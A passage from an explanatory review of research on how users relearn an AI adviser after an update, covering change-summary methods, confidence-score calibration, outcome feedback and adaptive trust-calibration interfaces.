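After a sharp shift, the disagreements between versions lie close together, and a few rules cover most of them. In one of the artificial loan tests, a single rule with two conditions covered them all. Shuffling scatters the disagreements, and even 550 rules miss half of them. With small noise, DeltaXplainer produces two rules that miss three quarters of the changed cases, and about half the cases they cover haven't changed. When Rida and colleagues required each rule to cover 10% of cases, DeltaXplainer found no rules for the noise condition. A user given that empty summary might conclude that nothing had changed.

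Overall accuracy hides this failure. The two noise rules correctly classify 95% of cases as agreement or disagreement, but the published figures imply that the versions disagreed on only about 5% of cases, so predicting agreement every time would have been about as accurate.

Bansal and colleagues doubted whether anyone can write a readable summary of an update. These results partly answer that doubt by showing that it depends on how the model changed. The changes in the tests were artificial, though, and accurate rules can still be useless to the people who need them. For example, one rule from the artificial loan data applies to applicants with a salary above 170,824.88 and an age above 129.62. It correctly describes the altered data, but no real applicant is that old. Rida and colleagues left testing the rules with users to future work.

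Other researchers have tried to give users more context. *What Changed?* (2021) compares models by approximating each with its own set of rules. Rida and colleagues say this method relies on input from the user. In *Interpretable differencing of machine learning models* (2023), Haldar, Saha and colleagues join two decision trees, each imitating one version, so that each difference appears with the decisions that lead to it. They argue that this helps users connect the change to their mental model, and report that the joined tree is concise and at least as faithful to the models as simpler approaches. A joined tree would show the loan officer that both versions refuse applicants with low incomes but only the new one then checks time in the job, which seems easier to remember than a range alone.

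### Comparing what each version relies on

A disagreement rule shows where two versions differ, but not which features are responsible. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) compares how much each version relies on each feature. For a given case, the method replaces each feature in turn with a typical value and records how far the model's score falls. It does this for both versions, then subtracts the old version's results from the new version's.

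Suppose that a positive score means refusal, and that the score for applicant 5 rises from −1.0 in the old version to 0.8 in the new one:

| Feature replaced | Fall in refusal score, old version | Fall in refusal score, new version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 0.1 | 1.7 | +1.6 |
| Income | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The differences add up to 1.7, and the score rose by 1.8, so time in the job accounts for most of the change. This leaves a gap of 0.1. Hemmat and Fatemi call the average size of this gap the Delta Conservation Error. Some gap is normal because replacing one feature at a time misses the effects of features in combination.

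Their other main measure, Behaviour-Attribution Coupling, is the correlation between the total change in reliance and the change in score across cases. A value near 1 means that the cases with the largest changes in reliance also have the largest changes in score.

Hemmat and Fatemi ran 45 comparisons, covering five types of model, three small public datasets and three pairs of versions for each. The versions differed in their settings, such as the depth of a tree, and not in their training data, so the study leaves out the most common reason for an update. Some results were very clean. One change of settings on breast cancer data gave a correlation of 0.998, and several cosmetic changes left the ten most important features identical and the gap at zero. (On the wine data, with only 13 features, any two lists of ten must share at least seven.)

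Other results were poor. For models that classify a case by its nearest neighbours, doubling the number of neighbours produced the largest shift on handwritten digits but a correlation of only 0.28. Gradient boosting, which combines many small trees, had an average correlation of 0.17. Random forests had the best average correlation, 0.81, but their gap averaged 29.6, compared with a total change in reliance of 36.2. For these models, the method was much better at identifying which cases had changed than at accounting for the change. Hemmat and Fatemi advise switching to another way of measuring reliance when the gap is large.

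They also propose rules of thumb for developers. They would treat an update as benign if the change in reliance is among the smallest quarter, the correlation is below 0.2, the top features barely move and the gap is near zero. When the change is larger and the correlation is above 0.6, they would go ahead if accuracy improves, after a person briefly checks the update. They recommend investigating a large change with a correlation below 0.2, or a major redistribution of reliance across features.

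The readmission doctor's update could pass the middle test. Its accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, and nothing in the correlation depends on whether the changed answers are right. If someone then checks 20 patients at random, with errors on 2% of them, the chance of seeing even one error is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Hemmat and Fatemi did not test the method with users, and they suggest human studies to set the thresholds. The output is more useful for helping a developer decide whether to investigate than for helping a doctor decide which patients to examine. Seeing different features may also have little effect on users, since changed explanations had no reliable effect on reliance in Wang and Yin's experiments.

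### Having a language model describe the differences

In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) give a language model a sample of cases with both versions' answers and ask it to describe, using numerical ranges, where the answers differ. To score the description, they give it to a second language model, along with new cases and one version's answers, and have that model predict the other version's answers. They do this both for predicting new answers from old and old from new.

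The researchers used data on blood donors, diabetes patients and car ratings to build pairs of models whose accuracy differed by no more than five percentage points but which disagreed on 15% to 30% of cases. The table gives the range across four language models for pairs of logistic regressions that disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases.

| Data | Correct predictions where the versions agree | Correct predictions where they disagree |
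|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 74–83% | 64–72% |
| Diabetes | 78–89% | 55–61% |
| Car ratings | 75–84% | 49–56% |

The headline result is an overall accuracy of up to 80%. This is at best slightly better than having no description, because a reader who assumed that the two versions were identical would score 75% to 80% on these pairs.

Accuracy on the disagreements is a better guide, but 50% is easy to reach there too. If the second model ignored both the description and the answer it received, and judged each patient from the medical details alone, it would make the same prediction in both directions and be right in exactly one of them. Accuracy with the descriptions was only slightly higher, averaging about 58% for diabetes and 53% for cars. Doda and colleagues compare their results with random guessing, but a comparison with the second model's accuracy without a description would be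 more useful.

For decision trees, descriptions improved when the researchers supplied the models' structure as well as their answers. On the blood donation data, GPT-4o's descriptions led to correct predictions on 73% of disagreements and 92% of agreements. The extra information added little for logistic regression and small neural networks. The method also worked well when the researchers corrupted one feature in the training data, a change that is closer to a real retraining. For logistic regression, prediction accuracy on the disagreements reached 82% with GPT-4o and 88% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

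The published samples are less reliable than these averages suggest. Claude wrote that the first version predicts a donation and the second does not, while GPT-4o wrote the opposite for what appears to be the same pair of models and nearly the same range of values. Both descriptions also refer to a last donation between about −90 and −60 months ago, because the researchers had rescaled the data, and this would make no sense to a loan officer or nurse. Another language model scored the descriptions, so the study did not test whether people could use even the better ones. The language models date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes, but a developer should still check a description against the recorded answers before sending it to anyone.

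Chat assistants add a further difficulty because they answer in free text, and two versions rarely give identical answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), a language model compared two versions' replies to 1,000 real user prompts, grouped the differences and summarised each group. A second method looked for patterns in another model's internal features. Both methods detected that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview's replies and 0.7% of the stable version's. Detecting this change without looking for tables specifically is a strength of both methods, but the use of tables hardly affects whether a user should believe an answer.

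In another test, the researchers used a model trained to assume that the user was female. Both methods missed this assumption because it rarely showed in the replies to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues point out that their evaluation, which used language models as judges, cannot detect differences that the methods overlooked. This matters to users because they may assume that any case the summary leaves out hasn't changed.

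### Explaining one changed answer

A user may want an explanation of why today's applicant got a different answer from a similar applicant last month, rather than a summary of the whole update. Hatherley proposes bi-factual explanations for this purpose. They compare two real cases and explain why the old version gave one answer in the first and the new version gave a different answer in the second.

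The more familiar counterfactual explanation compares a real case with an imagined one. For applicant 5, it might be, "The application would have succeeded with three years in the job." That helps the applicant, but the officer still doesn't know why someone with the same details got a loan in March. A bi-factual explanation might be, "The old version approved the March applicant mainly on income. The new version gives more weight to time in the job, and both applicants had only one year." Developers could build such explanations from feature differences like those in *Delta-Audit*, although Hatherley notes that researchers have paid little attention to building them.

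He argues that ordinary explanations cannot reduce update opacity because each describes only the current version. That seems too strong, because an officer who remembers the old explanation, or can look it up, can compare it with the new one herself. But she would have to do this for each case, and the two explanations might emphasise different features for reasons unrelated to the update.

Hatherley's worries about bi-factual explanations are more persuasive. A program that explains a complex model from outside can only approximate its reasoning, so its account of the change may be plausible but wrong. He cites research in which explanations looked reassuring even for untrained models, and other work in which adding explanations made overall performance worse. An officer who reads that the new version "gives more weight to time in the job" may find this sensible and accept a wrong refusal.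 Bi-factual explanations also add reading to each decision, which could overload her. Even a perfectly accurate explanation would show her only what to investigate, and she would still need the repayment records to find out which answer was right.

### Demonstrating old and new behaviour

Demonstrations avoid the problem of wording because users watch what each version does. *Assessing Policy Updates* tested them with a game in which an agent moves around a grid. The agent earned 4 points for collecting a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants first played three practice games themselves.

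Participants then went through five rounds. In each, a participant watched the agent play, reviewed its moves and entered a better move wherever she disagreed. The software then chose the next agent from a bank of six ready-made ones with different preferences, such as strong or weak avoidance of lava, rather than training the agent on her corrections. It considered only agents similar to the current one and picked the one whose moves matched the most corrections so far. Sensible corrections could therefore lead to a worse agent, as they can in real systems that learn from feedback.

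The researchers recruited 308 people through Prolific and excluded those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. The remaining 280 were in four groups:

| Group | People | What they saw after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 69 | A text notice, with the update installed automatically |
| Same board | 62 | Both versions on the board where they had made corrections |
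| Random board | 76 | Both versions on a random board from a set of 18 |
| Largest contrast | 73 | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most |

Participants in the last three groups chose which version to keep. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen version had the higher average score over the 18 boards. The largest-contrast group chose correctly more often than the same-board group (p = 0.003) and the random-board group (p < 0.0001). It also scored higher than the notice group, but that group made no choices, so its score is the share of updates that helped, 65%.

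Most of the advantage came from harmful updates. The largest-contrast group judged 72.7% of them correctly, compared with 42.0% for the same-board group. The published test statistic is consistent with 56 correct choices out of 77 and 29 out of 69, respectively. One person could contribute several choices, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the p-value of 0.0002 suggests, but the difference is still big enough to take seriously. The two groups differed little on helpful updates.

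When an update improved play on the board where the participant had made corrections, the same-board group recognised the improvement 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the largest-contrast group. But the same-board group wrongly generalised from that board to the others.

The same-board demonstrations led people to accept most of the harmful updates, but satisfaction ratings did not reflect this. The same-board group rated its demonstrations 4.98 on average and the largest-contrast group 4.90, not a significant difference. When asked whether the demonstrations showed how their feedback had changed the agent, the same-board group gave significantly higher ratings (5.06 against 4.55). A developer who chose between demonstrations by surveying users would have picked the same-board ones.

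Better choices led to better agents. The final agents in the largest-contrast group averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the notice group. Participants then decided whether to play a round for a bonus themselves or let the agent play it. The largest-contrast group chose the agent most often, but the difference was significant only against the random-board group (p = 0.02, one-sided test). In the largest-contrast group alone, people who let the agent play had better agents than those who didn't, which suggests that this group based the decision partly on how good their agents were.

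Choosing the most revealing board requires information that many developers lack. The software had the scoring rule and could calculate both versions' scores, so it could also have shown participants which version was better on average. A single extreme case can also mislead. If a new version scores one point more than the old one on 17 boards and ten points less on the eighteenth, it is better by about 0.4 points on average, but the board with the largest difference shows only the loss.

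The larger problem for advisers is that participants judged an agent that acted alone. They accepted or rejected a whole version and never took its advice on individual moves. The readmission doctor could rightly accept her new model and still keep trusting it on elderly patients, unless the demonstration happened to include one of its errors on them. To help her, developers would have to show cases from each patient group where the versions differ, then test whether she changes which recommendations she checks.

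### How much a user can absorb

None of these studies tested how many rules or examples people can remember and apply. In the box-sorting game, workers needed dozens of rounds to learn one short rule and did worse when the errors followed two rules, which is a reason to be cautious about giving officers many. Reading a rule is easier than discovering it, but the officer still has to recall it at the right moment.

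A summary can be made much shorter with little loss of accuracy. For the sharp shift in the electricity data, the summary had 45 rules with about seven conditions each, or roughly 310 conditions in total. When Rida and colleagues required each rule to cover at least 2.5% of cases, 3.4 rules remained, with about 12 conditions in total. Recall fell from 84% to 81%, and precision from 86% to 84%.

Whether a particular rule deserves a place on the card depends on how often the user will need it. As before, let *e* be the share of errors, *L* the harm from a missed error and *c* the effort of a check. If she will see *n* matching cases before the next update, learning the rule takes effort *m* and her checks catch every error, the rule is worth learning when

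*n* × (*e* × *L* − *c*) > *m*

Suppose an error does as much harm as losing 100 minutes of work, the advice is wrong in 10% of the cases that match a rule, checking a case takes five minutes and learning the rule takes 15. The rule then saves an average of five minutes per matching case, so an officer recovers the time she spent learning it after three such cases. If she sees ten applicants a day and the rule covers 20% of them, that takes a day and a half. If it covers 1%, it takes about 30 working days, and a model that changes every month will have changed again by then.

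Software could store the narrow rules and display one only when a case matches it, so users need not memorise them. Rida and colleagues note that their rules can explain individual changed predictions this way. This works when matches are rare, but with the shuffled electricity data, the 30 rules would match about four cases in ten, and the two versions would actually disagree in little more than half of those. An officer who saw that many messages might as well learn the new version from scratch.

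## Relearning from outcomes and confidence scores

When a change summary would be too long to use, people have to learn the new version of an adviser from its results. With outcome feedback, they learn after a decision whether the advice was right. Many advisers also display a confidence score, which estimates the chance that a particular answer is correct and can guide users before any outcomes arrive. The score helps only users who know how to read it, and an update can change what it means.

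Most experiments on this subject used an adviser that never changed. They show how fast people learn about an adviser from scratch, which may be faster than replacing what they already know. The three exceptions below are a chess study in which the adviser's accuracy changed permanently; the betting experiment, in which the system gave a few bad answers and then returned to normal; and a study of users who corrected a system as its accuracy changed.

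### Learning to read a score

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether 200 online participants could work out what an AI's confidence scores meant. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for one second. They then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%, and judged whether the AI was right. The researchers had made the number of dots in each colour identical, so looking at the dots didn't help. After every trial, participants learned whether their judgement was correct, and earned a cent if it was.

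The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, so always or never believing it was no better than guessing. The conditions differed only in how the confidence score related to the answer. The typical scores in the table are medians calculated from the published settings, and accuracy is the share of participants' judgements that were correct.

| Condition | Typical score, right answers | Typical score, wrong answers | Best rule | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
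|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | Believe above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | Believe above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | Believe above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | Believe below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI believed 62% of its wrong answers at first. By the last ten trials, they believed 19% of its wrong answers and still accepted 92% of its right ones.

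These scores were much easier to learn than most real ones are likely to be. Someone who interpreted them perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. The published settings imply that the overconfident AI was right about a quarter of the time at a score of 70% and about 95% of the time at 80%. Participants only had to learn the score above which to trust the AI. Even the standard score was not accurate as a percentage, since answers scored at 60% were right about 96% of the time. If the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped more, 50 trials might not be enough to learn them.

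### How each outcome changes the user's reading

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with two quantities. Baseline trust, *b*, determines how far the participant believes the AI when its score is 50%. Confidence sensitivity, *w*, determines how much her belief rises with the score. If *c* is the score and *v* is her estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then

ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

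When *b* is 0 and *w* is 1, her estimate *v* equals the AI's confidence score *c*. After each trial, she subtracts her estimate from the outcome to get δ, which is 1 − *v* if the AI was right and −*v* if it was wrong. She then adds α × δ to *b* and α × δ × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)) to *w*. The learning rate α is between 0 and 1, and can differ for *b* and *w* and for right and wrong answers.

In the fitted model, participants start with *b* at about 0.60 and *w* at about 0.69. A typical participant therefore gives the AI a 65% chance of being right when its score is 50%, and 83% when its score is 80%. Suppose the AI gives a wrong answer with a score of 80%. In the overconfident condition, the learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*, so *b* falls to 0.22 and *w* to 0.63. This one confident error lowers the participant's estimate from 83% to 75% for a score of 80%,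 and also from 65% to 55% for a score of 50%.

The starting values imply that participants at first believed any answer with a score above about 30%. By the end, the average values imply a cut-off of about 66% for the overconfident AI and 29% for the underconfident one, fairly close to the best cut-offs of 75% and 25%.

Li and Steyvers's model is more hopeful for experienced users than the Bayesian formula used earlier for the readmission doctor, in which long experience slows learning. Its learning rates stay constant, so how much a user adjusts her belief depends on how wrong it is, not on how many cases she based it on. The model matched 75% of participants' judgements, but a nine-minute session cannot show whether someone with a year's experience learns at the same rate.

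### When a high score means a wrong answer

In the reversed condition, participants at first accepted 51% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. In the last ten trials they accepted 73% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones. On average, they had partly learned to read the score backwards.

Few participants used the score in a way close to that average. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in this condition judged no more than 60% of answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. For the 44%, the model's estimate of final sensitivity to the score was 0.01, so they had stopped using it. The more successful participants had a sensitivity of −2.15, which means they had reversed their interpretation of the score. This was evidently harder than giving up the old interpretation.

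After a wrong answer, the successful group's learning rate for *w* was 0.50 and the other group's was 0.015. These rates describe the difference between the groups more than they explain it, because the researchers had divided participants by performance. A participant who guessed every time would have had a 13% chance of passing the 60% mark, so a few of the successful participants may have been lucky.

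The adviser in this experiment did not change, but the belief that a high score means a right answer resembles the outdated mental model of someone whose adviser has changed. A user who had relied on an older version's scores for a year would start with the same belief and much better evidence for it. An update is unlikely to reverse the whole scale, but it could reverse it for one group, for instance if the new readmission model gave its highest confidence scores to the elderly patients it gets wrong.

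### Not updating, and updating too little

Two users can learn equally slowly on average but in different ways. Suppose users should lower their estimate of the adviser's accuracy by ten points after each of four outcomes. Anna lowers hers by five points every time, while Ben lowers his by ten points twice and leaves it unchanged twice, so both make half the necessary change.

The data that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed look more like Ben, since about two thirds of participants' ratings of the AI did not change after an outcome. The slope comparing the actual changes with the Bayesian ones rises as the analysis leaves out more of these unchanged ratings:

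| Ratings included | Slope (1 = full Bayesian change) |
|---|---|
| All ratings in the comparison | 0.494 |
| Excluding ten-trial series best described as "no updating" | 0.682 |
| Only series with at least two changes | 0.719 |
| Only trials on which the rating changed | 0.949 |

The last figure has a 95% interval of 0.831 to 1.081. The analysis included only the trials on which people had visibly responded, so the figure does not show that they are good Bayesian learners.

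Participants were more likely to change their rating of the AI's accuracy after a surprising outcome. For a participant who expected the AI to be right 90% of the time, the published estimate implies that the odds of a change were about 2.9 times as high after a wrong answer as after a right one. Participants who never changed their rating saw outcomes just as surprising as the others did. On average, their ratings began and ended each task about 30 percentage points from the AI's real accuracy, while the other participants reduced their error from about 31 points to 21.

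In the original analysis of the same experiment, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants whose ratings showed a stronger belief in the AI's accuracy were substantially more likely to hand a decision to it.

The distinction matters for developers who want to help users after an update. Anna will relearn how well the adviser performs if she sees enough cases. Someone whose estimate doesn't respond to single outcomes may need to see the outcomes in another form. Biswas and colleagues suggest trying running totals of the adviser's performance or prompts to reflect on it, though they tested neither.

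### After a run of confident errors

In the betting experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors that people saw before the system returned to normal.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 | Earned from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
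| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |

A single error had no statistically reliable effect on bets. After five errors, as after the nine bad answers described earlier, people's judgement recovered more than their bets did. Participants bet on their own judgement of whether the system was right, so a low bet reflects doubt about that judgement as well as distrust of the system's answers.

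Low confidence scores on correct answers also reduced earnings. After five such answers, participants earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after five confident errors and 5.2 with no disruption. An update that made an adviser underconfident could therefore reduce users' earnings nearly as much as one that made it overconfident, although participants lowered their bets less in response to underconfidence.

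Participants also became more cautious on unaffected questions. In another version, the system answered both trivia and mathematics questions but made confident errors on only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. A doctor who discovers the new model's errors on elderly patients may start checking its advice on younger patients more often too, which adds unnecessary work to relearning if the model handles them well.

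### When the adviser gets worse for good

*Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a chess experiment that comes closer to a real update. In it, 100 people worked on 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final choice and received feedback. After puzzle 20, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for another.

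Liu (2026) reanalysed these data in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. In the group whose adviser got worse, 69.6% of final moves were good in puzzles 11 to 20. This fell to 20.8% over the next five puzzles, about what someone would score by copying every suggestion, then rose to 32.8% over the last five. The moves participants chose before seeing advice showed no comparable disruption, so the loss came from how they used the advice.

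The 12-point improvement (95% interval 5 to 19) shows that people were learning from the outcomes, but ten puzzles were too few for most of them to recover. Of the 48 participants in this group whose earlier scores were high enough to analyse, only four (8.3%) returned to 90% of their earlier performance. That standard is demanding because their earlier scores included the help of a good adviser, and a participant who learns to ignore a bad adviser can do no better than she would alone. The workers in the box-sorting game did recover, but they had 75 objects in which to learn a short rule, and they had a perfect way to check any answer.

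### Telling users that the scores are wrong

A developer who knows that a new version is overconfident could tell users. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and confidence score, and could then change their answers. The AI was right on 70% of photos in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

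In both experiments, participants practised on ten photos, answered questions about the AI and then judged 30 more photos without feedback. In one experiment, the practice had no feedback either. In the other, the researchers told participants beforehand whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback on each practice photo and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the practice. The table compares participants with and without this support.

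| AI's confidence | Recognised it correctly | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Accuracy gained from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 26% → 74% | 41% → 32% | 73% → 80% | 7.2 → 8.0 points |
| Underconfident | 29% → 76% | 30% → 32% | 83% → 80% | 6.5 → 7.0 points |
| Well calibrated | no significant change | 28% → 29% | 73% → 73% | 11.9 → 12.5 points |

With the overconfident AI, people followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, and their decisions did not significantly improve. They trusted the AI's predictions less (4.4 instead of 5.2), although it was as accurate as before. With the underconfident AI, the support helped people recognise the problem but did not significantly change their reliance or accuracy.

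The jump in recognition is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had told participants the answer. Participants could hardly have learned it from ten photos. If an AI's confidence scores average 80% and it gets seven of the ten right, it has only one fewer correct answer than its scores imply. A user would need about 110 outcomes to have an 80% chance of telling 70% accuracy from 80% at the usual 5% significance level.

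The wording may also have encouraged under-reliance. The researchers explained overconfidence with the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That gap of 20 points is twice the real one, so people who took the example literally would have discounted the scores too heavily. A ten-point discount would have left the AI at 70% on average, still slightly better than the 65.1% that participants scored without help. A more useful statement might have been "When the score is 80%, the answer is right about 70% of the time." Li and colleagues did not test a statement like this, and because they combined their own statement with feedback, it is unclear which of the two caused the under-reliance.

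In a study of art judgements, Liu also found that participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. In another study, on logical reasoning, a tutorial reduced self-assessment errors by about a third among people who had misjudged their own performance, but people who took the tutorial did no better when the AI's advice was misleading.

The well-calibrated AI helped people most, with or without support. This favours correcting the scores over explaining what is wrong with them, as Li and colleagues also recommend. If a developer recalibrates the scores after every update, so that 80% still means 80%, users can keep reading them as before. The developer has to do this separately for each important group of cases. If the new readmission model gave every patient a score of 98%, its scores would match its overall accuracy but be eight points too high for elderly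 patients.

### Late, rare and one-sided outcomes

There is little evidence on whether outcome feedback improves final decisions. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies that compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only ten gave outcome feedback, and none varied it experimentally.

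When people saw explanations of the AI's answers but got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results, though the studies may also have differed in other ways. If they are right, a developer who explains a new version should also show users how its answers turned out.

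Many users never get feedback on whether the advice was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted to a language model's accuracy within a few rounds when they saw the correct answers, but it also points out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice come late, and that historical or political questions may never be settled. Even a clear result can be hard to trace to one piece of advice. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), participants received recommendations from several AI advisers throughout a game, and they could not tell from a poor final score which recommendation was to blame.

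Late feedback is a bigger problem when the model is updated often. If a hospital replaces its readmission model every month and outcomes take 30 days, every outcome the doctor sees follows advice from a version that is no longer in use. The hospital could label each outcome with the version that gave the advice. It could also run the new version on last month's patients, whose outcomes are already known, and let the doctor practise on those cases. That takes some training time, but she would not have to wait for new patients' outcomes to learn when the new version is wrong.

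When users see fewer outcomes, they need proportionally more cases to learn. If the doctor relies on outcomes and learns only one in ten of them, she has to check about 230 elderly patients instead of 22.

An employer could ask users to report errors, but giving feedback can lower their trust in the system. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), participants who corrected the system also thought it was significantly less accurate than the other participants did, regardless of how its accuracy changed.

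Outcomes can also be one-sided, because lenders have no repayment records for the people they refuse. If an update makes the adviser too generous, loan officers will eventually see the extra defaults. But if it makes the adviser too strict, they can't find out whether the newly refused applicants would have repaid, however many applicants they see.

The lender could test the new version's refusals by approving a few of the applicants it has begun to refuse, chosen at random. Suppose it lends to five of them. If 90% of such people repay, there is a 92% chance that at least four of the five will. If only 40% repay, the chance is 9%. Five loans can therefore distinguish a serious mistake from a sensible refusal fairly well, though about three would default if the adviser was right. But the lender may have to wait years for the results, and by then it may have replaced the model again.

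## Interfaces that detect misplaced trust and prompt the user

A doctor may need months of outcomes to notice that her AI adviser has changed. Software that records every case could detect the change sooner, and it can also track whether she still follows the advice as she did before. In adaptive trust calibration, an interface uses this information to determine when to prompt her.

For each decision, the software estimates how reliable the adviser currently is and how much the user trusts it, inferring trust from the user's behaviour or ratings. If the two estimates differ by more than a set amount, the software intervenes with a warning, an explanation or a forced pause. This is meant to interrupt over-trust that would otherwise sustain itself. For example, a doctor who has stopped checking the advice on elderly patients never sees the errors that would make her start checking again.

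In three of the studies below, the quality of the adviser's work changed during the session. None of the studies replaced a model with a newer version, but these three give some idea of what prompting the user could do after an update.

### An early test with a simulated drone

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, inferred trust from users' choices rather than measuring it directly. They reasoned that a user who hands a task to a machine expects it to do better than she would. If the machine is less reliable than she is, her choice is a sign of over-trust. The software can therefore detect over-trust using only her choice and an estimate of whether she or the machine is more reliable.

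Participants flew a simulated drone along a road. At each checkpoint, they either looked for potholes in a photo themselves or left the inspection to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time at the first six checkpoints, then a thunderstorm reduced its accuracy to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout. During the storm, four groups received a cue whenever they chose automatic inspection and had also done so at one of the previous two checkpoints. A fifth group received no cue.

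| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

The group without cues did not significantly change its behaviour, despite the thunder, the dark photos and the falling indicator. All four groups with cues did more inspections themselves, but only the group shown the written message ("This choice might not be a good idea") did significantly more than the group without cues. During the storm, the message group was also significantly better than the group without cues at telling damaged roads from sound ones.

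Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the written message probably did help. Participants were right on nearly 90% of the inspections they did themselves in the storm, so increasing the share they did themselves by 41 percentage points should raise accuracy by about 16 points. The observed difference was 12 points. The analysis covered only 116 people across the five groups, after Okamura and Yamada excluded 78 who had flown off course and run out of time.

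The researchers had set the drone's reliability themselves, so the software always had information about when the drone had become worse than its user. It would lack that information after a model update.

### How CRiDiT estimates reliability and trust

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that detects misplaced trust and prompts the user, and tested it with 15 people on hiring, financial or legal tasks. At each of 144 steps, the participant made a request, read the answer, accepted or rejected it and gave four ratings. CRiDiT scored the chatbot's trustworthiness and the participant's trust, each from 0 to 1.

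The chatbot's score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a general knowledge test. It then changed as a hidden observer labelled events as good or bad and rated their severity. CRiDiT converts each event into three shares of evidence, for "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided", and combines them with the evidence so far. The following example, calculated from the published settings, shows the effect of one fault of the highest severity.

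| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting evidence | 0.850 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Fault | 0.054 | 0.504 | 0.442 |
| Combined | 0.699 | 0.235 | 0.066 |

CRiDiT calculates the last row by multiplying each share in the first row by each share in the second. If both shares support the same verdict, their product goes to that verdict. If one is undecided, the product goes to the other's verdict. The trustworthy share of 0.850 and the untrustworthy share of 0.504 contradict each other, so CRiDiT divides their product, 0.428, between the two verdicts in the ratio 0.850 to 0.504. The score is the trustworthy share plus half the undecided share, so it falls from 0.925 to about 0.73. Dividing contradictions this way stops a long good record from masking a serious fault. The starting shares for each kind of event are guesses that seemed plausible in piloting, and Ding and colleagues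 did not test how much the results depend on them.

The participant's trust score began as the average of her answers to a questionnaire, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At each step, CRiDiT updated it from her decision to accept or reject the answer, which carried 84.5% of the weight, and from her ratings of her own confidence, the answer's reliability and predictability, and the importance of the task. The formula is

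trust = *b* + *a* × *u*

where *b* is the share of evidence that she trusts the chatbot, *u* is the uncertain share, and *a* is the proportion of that uncertainty counted as trust.

CRiDiT then subtracts the chatbot's score from the participant's. A gap of more than 0.06 in legal tasks, 0.07 in financial tasks or 0.08 in hiring tasks counts as over-trust, and an equally large negative gap counts as under-trust. When a participant over-trusts the chatbot, the interface displays a request to verify the output because the system can make mistakes. When a participant under-trusts it, the interface displays a message that the system generally performs well and can be relied on.

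The design can also respond by giving the language model an extra instruction. When users trust too much, the model should explain its uncertainty and limits. When they trust too little, it should correct a known flaw or, if asked, explain more.

### What happened when the chatbot got worse

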